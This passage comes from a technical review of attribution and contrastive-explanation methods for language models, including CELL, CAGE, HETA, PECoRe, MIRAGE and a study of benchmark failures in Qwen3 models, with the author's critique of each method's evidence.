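As a practical test, they used the scores to rerank documents in a search system. On the Natural Questions dataset, a summary measure of how many relevant documents the system found rose from 84.2 to 88.5. Reranking by attention weights reached 88.4 with much less computation. On another dataset, the same measure fell from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original labels and rose from 84.5 to 86.4 with extra labels from a language model. These figures measure how useful the scores are for search, and the 0.1-point lead over attention on Natural Questions gives little reason to prefer Shapley values for that purpose.

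In the methods so far, a score belongs to a part of the original prompt. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for a changed prompt whose response contrasts with the original one. They call this a contrastive explanation, but it is a counterfactual explanation like those of MiCE. Their search looks for the prompt $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; d(x_0, x) \quad \text{such that} \quad g\big(x_0, M(x_0), M(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

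Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, $M(x)$ is the model's response to $x$, and $d$ counts the edits. The user chooses the threshold $\delta$ and the scoring function $g$, which might measure whether the new response contradicts the old one or is less helpful.

In one example, someone asks Llama 3.1 about right-wing conservatism, and the model replies that political trends are complex. When the edited prompt mentions only conservatism, the model gives the opposite answer. Neither the user nor the method had to specify that answer's wording in advance.

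The simpler of their two search methods masks each word in turn, has another model fill the gap and sends every edited prompt to the model under study. It keeps the best edit and repeats the process with the remaining words. A 20-word prompt requires up to 210 responses, and a 200-word prompt up to 20,100. CELL, the main method, divides a fixed budget of calls between new edits of the original prompt and further edits of the most promising versions. The number of calls levelled off as long documents grew longer.

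Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions. Depending on how many words it edited at a time, CELL found a contradictory response for 58 to 71 per cent of prompts with the smaller of two Llama models, and for 66 to 79 per cent with the larger one. It found a less helpful response more often, for 88 to 95 per cent of prompts. In a separate comparison, they asked a language model to rewrite the prompt to get a contradictory response. A classifier judged 12 to 15 per cent of the resulting responses contradictory, compared with 75 to 85 per cent for CELL. But CELL uses a classifier of this kind to guide its search, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

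CELL doesn't need probabilities from the model it explains, so it works with chatbots that return only text. But such a model may sample its words at random. Two runs of the same prompt might then contradict each other, and the search could attribute the difference to an edit that had no effect. The contradiction score compares the original response with itself, which corrects for classifier errors but not for this randomness. Running the original and edited prompts several times each would be a better check.

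### Five choices behind one explanation

ContextCite and CELL would give different kinds of answers about the same prompt, even if both worked perfectly. Nguyen explains such differences with an Attribution Contract, which lists five choices behind an explanation: the score, what is held fixed, the output, the generation process and the tokens eligible for credit. The table applies the contract to three questions about the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir".

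| Choice | What helped the model predict "noir"? | What in the prompt led to "noir", given the words before it? | What in the prompt led to the whole translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of the translation |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
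| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible tokens | Prompt and generated prefix | Prompt | Prompt |

Holding the prefix fixed keeps "Le chien est" in the model's input but gives those words no score. In Integrated Gradients, the analyst can do this by giving them the same embeddings in the baseline as in the real input. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for each of them, and the remaining scores account for the change the prompt makes when the French words are already there.

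The generation process matters when explaining models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills it in over several rounds. One could explain its output by stage instead of by token, for example by finding the round in which "Paris" became its answer for the capital of France.

Nguyen's main warning is against calculating an answer to the question in the table's first column and reading it as an answer to the question in the second. He calls this the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false statement. The words just before the error have high scores and the document has low ones, so a developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. But those scores only measure what helped to predict the next word. A misleading passage in the document may have led the model to write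 the earlier words, in which case the developer would be trying to fix the text generation when the problem was in the document.

In the measurements mentioned earlier, the generated prefix received 29 per cent of the attribution, the question 25 per cent, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, 10 per cent. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, so the scores had not simply shifted to the prompt in proportion. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Switching from the logit to the log-probability changed the ranking by a similar amount, with a correlation of 0.57.

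These figures come from 120 factual questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. Longer answers have longer prefixes, which might receive a larger share. Nguyen used only Integrated Gradients and ran these comparisons on a single mixture-of-experts model, where the method has large approximation errors. Part of the disagreement between rankings may come from those errors rather than the change of question.

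The contract also determines how to test an explanation. For scores that explain the original answer, Nguyen recommends changing only the eligible tokens and measuring the probability of that same answer. Generating a new answer, as TextGenSHAP and CELL do, tests a different claim. A contrastive score also has to be reported with its foil. In the translation of "your", even switching between two reasonable foils changed the result.

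### Influence through earlier words

Holding the prefix fixed misses indirect influence when a model reasons in steps. In a long calculation, the last sentence may depend almost entirely on the one before it, which depends on numbers in the question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method, CAGE, that traces this influence back to the prompt.

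CAGE starts from a matrix like Inseq's and works with any attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each token and zeros in the rows of the prompt, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ contains direct influence, $A^2$ contains influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends because a token can only affect later tokens.

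Suppose a model translates "black dog" as "chien noir". "Chien" gets 0.9 of its influence from "dog" and 0.1 from "black". "Noir" gets 0.5 from "black", 0.1 from "dog" and 0.4 from "chien". CAGE divides that 0.4 between the English words in the same proportions as the influence on "chien", giving 0.36 to "dog" and 0.04 to "black". The total influence on "noir" is then 0.54 from "black" and 0.46 from "dog".

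The score for "dog" shows a weakness of this calculation. "Dog" is translated as "chien", which is masculine, so the adjective is "noir" and not the feminine "noire". Multiplying these two influences gives "dog" credit for the choice of "noir" over "noire". But replacing "dog" with "cat" wouldn't change the adjective, because "chat" is also masculine. The paper describes the propagation as a simplified linear model, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

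The main test used mathematical word problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." inserted several times. A good explanation of the final answer should credit all the real sentences in the problem. The test measures coverage, the fraction of those sentences whose share of the credit is within 50 per cent of an equal share. For each of five attribution methods, the table compares CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct scores. The figures are averages over two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models.

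| Attribution method | Direct scores only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Erasure, measured on all next-token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Replacement with predicted text | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Erasure, measured on the answer's log-probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of method and model, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. Most of the gain came from the two methods that started with the lowest scores. Coverage is also higher when credit is spread evenly, and passing scores back through many intermediate sentences tends to even them out. A faithful explanation could have low coverage if one number in the problem mattered much more than the others.

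The deletion tests, which don't assume equal importance, measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell as prompt sentences were removed in order of their scores. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by 16 per cent on average, and in all 40 comparisons across two other datasets, by 11 per cent on average. This is stronger evidence that indirect influence matters, although the tests cover only models with up to eight billion parameters.

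CAGE would be difficult to combine with a foil because it discards negative scores, which mark evidence for the foil in a contrastive explanation. The paper argues that negative scores become unstable when passed through the graph, and reports that keeping them made the explanations less faithful. The earlier words would also need their own foils. "Blanc" is a sensible alternative to "noir", but the analyst would still have to choose a foil for "chien".

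HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, deals with the generated prefix in a different way. It explains one next-token prediction at a time and tries to capture how the tokens before it act together. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in each token separately. HETA adds information from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the effect of one change depends on another:

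$$q(X + \Delta) \approx q(X) + \nabla q \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a change in the embeddings and $H$ is the Hessian. Unlike the gradient, the Hessian has entries for pairs of words, and those for "black" and "chien" could show that "black" raises the score of "noir" more when a masculine noun is already in the sentence.

HETA combines this with a gate that restricts credit according to causal and semantic connections, and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because the divergence covers every possible next token, it can show that an input word matters without showing which alternatives the word rules out. It is never negative, so it does not distinguish evidence for the target from evidence for a foil.

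Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA was more faithful and more robust than strong existing methods. It is also slower, needs more memory and becomes less efficient on long texts. A complete Hessian for 100 tokens with 768 numbers each would have about 5.9 billion entries, and doubling the length would quadruple that. Pramanik and colleagues plan to try approximations that store less of the Hessian or use only some of the model's layers. Unlike CAGE, HETA doesn't pass credit from "chien" back to "dog", so an analyst explaining a whole answer still has to decide how to combine its scores across tokens.

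## From 2022: what explanations of generation have shown about models

Yin and Neubig also used contrastive scores to study what evidence GPT-2 uses for different kinds of word choice, such as "he" rather than "she" or a singular noun rather than a plural. They expected foils of the same grammatical type to depend on the same evidence. If the name "James" counts against "she", for example, it should also count against "her" and "herself".

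### Sorting 10,000 foils

Their targets were the ten most frequent words of each major part of speech, and their foils were the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For each target, they drew 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and scored every sentence against every foil, producing five million explanations per target. They then joined each foil's 500 rows of scores into one list and used the k-means algorithm to group foils with similar lists.

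They used only the two gradient methods because they thought erasure would take too much computation, although it might have been faster with this many foils.

| Target | Some of the foils in one group | What most of them have in common |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | female pronouns |
| man | fruit, ship, glass, tree | things rather than people |
| page | tabs, icons, boxes, doors | plural nouns |
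| go | causes, looks, needs, makes | singular verb forms |
| going | got, won, told, went | past tense |
| black | white, red, green, brown | colours |
| black | Asian, Chinese, English, Italian | origin or nationality |

Embeddings place related words near each other, so Yin and Neubig checked whether the groups merely repeated that by looking up the nearest neighbours of each group's most frequent word. The neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "it", and those of "fruit" are mostly other foods, singular and plural. The groups therefore reflect distinctions that the nearest neighbours do not.

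A short calculation shows what the groups mean. Let $S^{*}(t, f)$ be the gradient × input score of an input word for target $t$ against foil $f$, based on logits. If we compare two foils $f$ and $g$, the target cancels out:

$$S^{*}(t, f) - S^{*}(t, g) = S^{*}(g, f)$$

Two foils therefore fall into the same group when the preceding words do little to favour one over the other. The target affects the grouping only through the choice of sentences. "She" and "her" are grouped together, apart from other words, which suggests that the text before a pronoun often contains evidence about gender.

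Yin and Neubig also looked at which input words had the highest scores. In a sentence about general relativity, "relativity" favoured "black" over other colours, presumably because "hole" was coming next. The verbs "dating" and "traced" favoured "back" over other adverbs, and "age" and "least" favoured numbers over other words. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the text often contained a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the other gender. The scores suggest which name to replace to find out why GPT-2 chose the wrong pronoun.

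The evidence consists of selected examples. Yin and Neubig don't report what share of the groups matched a grammatical category, and some groups are hard to interpret. One group of foils for "five" begins with "the", "to", "a" and "in", which have little in common except being frequent. Yin and Neubig also found no groups that separated singular from plural pronouns. They suggest that this choice often follows from other choices, such as whether to use a pronoun or a name.

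### Occupations, pronouns and the Eiffel Tower

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". In the Inseq paper, Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into a sentence meaning "He/She is a ..." and translated each one with a Turkish-to-English system. The system used "she" for five and never used a gender-neutral form. The translations alone show this bias.

Sarti and colleagues then looked for traces of it in the attribution scores. They ranked the occupations by score and compared the ranking with one based on American labour statistics, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. They compared scores for the pronoun the system chose with how far each occupation was from an equal split between men and women, and scores for the contrast between "she" and "he" with the percentage of women. Asterisks mark statistically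 significant correlations.

| Measure | Chosen pronoun, compared with gender imbalance | "She" versus "he", compared with percentage of women |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pronoun | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Gradient norm of "o" | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Gradient norm of the occupation | 0.25* | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, "o" | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients, occupation | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input, "o" | −0.11 | 0.22* |
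| Gradient × input, occupation | 0.22* | −0.01 |

The strongest correlation is for the difference in probability, which requires no attribution. This is better evidence for comparing two outputs than for explaining the comparison, though Sarti and colleagues take it as support for contrastive methods. Only four of the 12 correlations for attribution scores are significant, and none of those is for Integrated Gradients.

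The results for the contrast are also puzzling, because the occupation's scores have almost no correlation with the percentage of women for two of the three methods, while the scores of the unchanging "o" do correlate. The occupation is the only word that changes from one Turkish sentence to the next, so it must cause any difference in the probabilities. One possible reason is that Sarti and colleagues reduced every token's scores to a norm, which has no sign, so an occupation that strongly favours "she" can get the same score as one that strongly favours "he". They present the study as a demonstration of the software, not a definitive analysis of bias.

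Sarti and colleagues also examined a system that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn", meaning "his". For "zijn", "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine Dutch noun the system had already written, scored 0.13. This suggests that the mistake began with the noun. However, "her" had the highest score, 0.21, and because the scores have no sign, we can't tell whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the Dutch noun became more important for predicting the correct pronoun, "haar".

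Their other case study looked for the place where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the target is "Paris" and the foil might be "Rome". Their method, Contrastive Attribution Tracing, applies gradient × input to the activations inside the model. If $h_i^l$ is the list of numbers at position $i$ after layer $l$, its score is

$$S(h_i^l) = \nabla_{h_i^l}\big(q(\text{Paris}) - q(\text{Rome})\big) \cdot h_i^l$$

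Averaging the scores over 1,000 factual statements produced a map resembling one that Meng and colleagues made in 2022 with activation patching. Both maps show an important site at the last token of the subject (the end of "Eiffel Tower", for example), in layers well before the final ones.

GPT-2's answer shows that it can recall the fact, but not where in the network the recall happens. Patching had already found the location, so the main gain from Contrastive Attribution Tracing was speed. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas patching has to test the positions and layers separately. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the causal guarantees of patching. They conclude that the two methods agree by comparing two heatmaps, so the agreement is about the average pattern and may not hold for individual facts.

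### Finding the words that depend on context

In all these studies, the researchers chose in advance which word to explain and which foil to use. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that makes both choices automatically. The method, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), looks for words in a translation that depend on earlier sentences.

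Suppose a system translates a question about some people in a hotel as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?", using the feminine "elles" because of an earlier sentence. PECoRe works in two steps:

1. It runs the system through the same French words again without the earlier sentences, and compares the next-word probabilities at each position. A large change marks a word as context-sensitive.
2. It gives the system only the words before the marked one, here "Sont-", and lets it continue without the earlier sentences. The system now predicts "ils", which becomes the foil. Attribution then traces the preference for "elles" back to particular words in the earlier sentences.

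Sarti and colleagues compared several formulas for measuring the change in the first step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary, did at least as well as formulas that used only the probability of the chosen word. An attribution-based measure, the share of the total gradient norm that fell on the context, did poorly. The step that finds context-sensitive words therefore works best with the model's output probabilities alone, and attribution is useful afterwards, for finding the cause.

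They tried two gradient scores for the second step. One uses the probability of a word with context minus its probability without context. The second probability doesn't depend on the context words, so subtracting it, as the formula is written, doesn't change their scores, and the result is an ordinary gradient norm.

The other score uses the gradient of the divergence. With $P$ for the probabilities with context and $P_0$ for those without, the gradient for a context word $c$ is

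$$\nabla_c\, D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{w \in V} \log\frac{P(w)}{P_0(w)}\; \nabla_c P(w)$$

The logarithm is positive for words the context made more probable, such as "elles", and negative for words it made less probable, such as "ils". This version is contrastive, but it compares many words at once instead of one target with one foil.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English-to-French examples in which people had marked the ambiguous word and the words that resolve it. The two gradient scores were the most robust at finding the resolving words, but their success varied widely across examples. The best single attention head lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to find the context-sensitive words first. These tests measure plausibility because they compare PECoRe's results with what people marked.

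The outputs alone had already shown that a correct word doesn't prove that a system used the context. The larger of two bilingual systems translated the ambiguous pronoun correctly in 83 per cent of one set of examples, but it got the pronoun right with context and wrong without it in only 58 per cent of the set. In many of the other examples, the masculine default happened to be correct.

Sarti and colleagues then applied PECoRe to translations that nobody had annotated, and found mistakes they might not have thought to look for:

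- A system translated a rugby score of "26-00" as "26:00". PECoRe traced this to "10:00", the kick-off time in the previous sentence.
- A system used "elles" for the King and Madam Elizabeth, where French requires "ils". PECoRe traced the pronoun to a "mob of market women" in the previous sentence.

Comparing the translations with and without context would show that the context had caused both errors, since the system produced the correct pronoun and no colon when it translated the sentence alone. Attribution identifies a more specific possible cause, which an analyst could test by changing "10:00" to "ten o'clock" and translating the sentence again.

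### From context to citations

A chatbot that searches for documents before it answers also has a context, and users may want to know which document each statement came from. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapted PECoRe for this purpose, as a method called MIRAGE. MIRAGE compares the model's predictions with and without the documents, marks the words whose predictions change most, and uses the word the model would have written without the documents as the foil. Both probabilities in the contrast now come from the run with documents, so subtracting one from the other does affect the scores. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

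Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on short answers in five languages. Annotators had recorded whether each document supported the answer. Qi and colleagues kept only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples whose answers they could reproduce, so that they were explaining the model that had written the answer. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in 83.4 per cent of cases without tuning and 86.7 per cent after Qi and colleagues set its threshold on 142 annotated examples. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, which judges whether one text supports another, reached 84.2 per cent when everything was first translated into English and 68.0 per cent otherwise.

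For longer answers, they compared MIRAGE with self-citation, in which the model writes citations as part of its answer. They had no human annotations for these answers and used the same 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. F1 combines precision, which falls when an answer cites unnecessary documents, and recall, which falls when the citations don't fully support a sentence.

| Model and citation method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
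|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Both models had left more than half of their sentences without any citation, and much of the gain probably comes from those sentences. Neither model was trained specifically to write citations, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that were.

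One disagreement shows why such citations are hard to judge. Someone asked how a library bar code can set off an alarm, and the model's answer included the claim that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. A retrieved document about home security said only that entering the code stops the siren. Self-citation and the judge model both linked the claim to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim.

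But MIRAGE is supposed to show what influenced the model, and an answer about library books would probably not mention a keypad unless this document had influenced it. MIRAGE may have missed the influence because it marks only words whose sensitivity is well above the average for the answer. If other words depend even more on the documents, a sentence that clearly draws on one can go uncited.

As evidence, high agreement with annotators has the same weakness, because the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether it influenced the model. Qi and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's internals are inherently more faithful than an outside judge, but the agreement figures don't test this. Removing a cited document and measuring the change in the answer's probability would test it more directly.

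Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) object in *LAQuer* that methods like MIRAGE select which parts of an answer to explain and often give only partial evidence for short passages, so readers must search the surrounding text for the rest. *LAQuer* instead lets the reader highlight a claim. If the claim contains a word like "they", the system works out who "they" are before looking for the source. Like MIRAGE's annotators, Hirsch and colleagues are concerned with whether the source supports the claim.

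### 926 mistakes on standard tests

Tan and colleagues asked whether contrastive attribution can explain ordinary mistakes on benchmarks. They collected 926 failures, mostly from the 0.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-0.6B. For the GAIA2 benchmark, they used the four-billion-parameter version.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average input, in tokens | Failures | Share they could analyse |
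|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions about format and wording | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Act as an agent, using simulated apps | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solve mathematical problems | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Write short programs | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

The last column is low mainly because of the rule that replacing the first wrong token with the foil must lead to a correct answer. On EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues also could not identify a first wrong token in 43 per cent of the failures. The percentages imply about 196 usable cases, 145 of them outside GAIA2. But an appendix lists only 57 there, so it is unclear how many cases some of the results are based on.

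The rule also biases the sample towards mistakes that depend on one bad choice. It excludes mistakes that build up over many steps, which are probably harder to explain with the scores for a single token.

For each usable case, they applied AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation described earlier, to the logit difference between the wrong token and the foil. A positive score means an input token favoured the mistake. Two authors then judged whether the scores explained the failure. If the scores did not, they examined the attribution graph, which traces the preference through the layers.

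Researchers judged that the input scores explained most of the failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one IFEval case, the user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, because it should count against writing a comma. Its score was negative in the four-billion-parameter version of the model but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

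The output alone shows that the model broke the instruction. The scores also show that the word "commas" did not make the comma less likely, but not whether the model ignored the word or misused it. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues praise AttnLRP for giving "commas" relatively high importance in the same example. If that importance was positive, the word may have made a comma more likely, which is a different problem from giving the instruction too little weight.

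The choice of cases also partly explains the pattern of too little weight. If the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, and the model gave the wrong token a higher logit, then the evidence for the mistake must outweigh the evidence against it. Almost any failure can therefore be described as too little weight on the relevant words, so the useful information is which words the scores identify.

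People also found the cases difficult to classify. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases on whether the scores or the graph explained the failure. After the discussion, they agreed in 88 per cent of 34 further EvalPlus cases. They reported no new agreement figures for the other tests.

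A test on 60 failures gives stronger evidence that the scores are useful. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the gradient method. The scores can therefore help someone find the words to change in a prompt. But they counted a case as fixed even if the new first choice was also wrong, and they did not compare the methods with masking random tokens.

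### When the input scores were not enough

In another IFEval case, a user asked for two names for a tonic, written in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request first. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. It should then have begun its answer with "<<", but it wrote "First". The logit difference was 5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as probable as "<<".

"First" in the prompt had a large positive score, and "<<" and "brackets" had substantial negative ones. Tan and colleagues considered these scores insufficient and turned to the graph. The influence of "First" and "<<" grew at similar rates until layer 16, where that of "<<" rose sharply from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". The influence of "First" then increased by large amounts in layers 18, 20 and 23, and that of "<<" did so in layers 22 and 24. In the end, "First" had more influence.

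The graph shows where in the network "First" came out ahead, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model went on copying the prompt, where the sentence after the request begins "First repeat the request above". The high input score for "First" suggests this. One could test it by starting that sentence with another word and seeing whether the model copies that word instead.

The graph was least helpful for mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is approximately 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit when the correct digit is 1. The prompt contains no answer to copy, so the model has to calculate it. Input scores can show that the model used 1.0175 and 20, but not what went wrong in the calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons, which their graphs combine into one node per position and layer.

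They also tried to classify failures by the shape of the graph, using the 23 of the 57 cases in the appendix that the input scores had not explained. They found three groups according to how the preference grew from layer to layer, but one contained only three cases, and the groups didn't match the sources of the preference. The position of the largest changes was more consistent, usually in the last six to eight of the 28 layers. Tan and colleagues recommend intervening there to correct mistakes, but did not test whether that works.

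### Do larger and later models fix the cause?

Tan and colleagues also tested the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. The larger models preferred the correct token in most of these cases. The scores of the input tokens also became more negative, including the scores of the instructions, which had not counted against the mistake in the smallest model. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons.

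The choice of cases favours the larger models, because every case is one that the smallest model got wrong. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 30 per cent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. The second model will be right on 70 per cent of the prompts that the first failed, so it will appear to have corrected most of the first model's mistakes. A fair comparison would also include the prompts that the larger models failed, or use all the prompts.

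The scores are also not independent evidence of an improvement. When a model changes its preference from the wrong token to the right one, the logit difference becomes negative, so the scores, which roughly add up to it, must become more negative overall. They can show how the change is distributed across the input. The shift in the scores for the instructions is consistent with larger models giving them more weight, but the scores for the task and the answer so far shifted as well.

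The same problem affects their study of training. They selected failures from an early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think, saved after 1,000 steps of training on example answers, and scored the same cases at later checkpoints. The logit differences fell steadily, and the largest change in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

The selection effect should be strongest there. Some of the failures at step 1,000 were probably near misses that another checkpoint would have got right even without any overall improvement. A later drop, between steps 8,000 and 10,000, is harder to explain this way, although a later checkpoint may also share fewer of the original mistakes because it has changed more. Selecting failures from several checkpoints and tracking them across both earlier and later ones would separate these effects from real learning.

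The evidence on models that reason before answering is limited. For every test except GAIA2, Tan and colleagues turned off the mode in which Qwen3 writes out its reasoning first. They turned it on for 21 IFEval cases. The annotations stayed the same in 16 of them. In four others, the reasoning led to a different mistake or a different foil, and in the remaining case the output never ended. These cases involve short instructions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a long chain of reasoning.

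GAIA2 is closer to how people use agents. Its inputs average more than 12,000 tokens, and a wrong token can commit the agent to an action that makes the task impossible, such as writing to a folder it has not yet located. One could see from a log that the agent skipped the search. Attribution can suggest which part of the input led it to do so, which is less tedious than deleting passages one at a time to find out. But Tan and colleagues could analyse only 17 per cent of the failures, and in all of these a single token would have put the agent back on course. The models in their study had at most about eight billion parameters, and larger agents may fail in ways that are harder to trace to one token.
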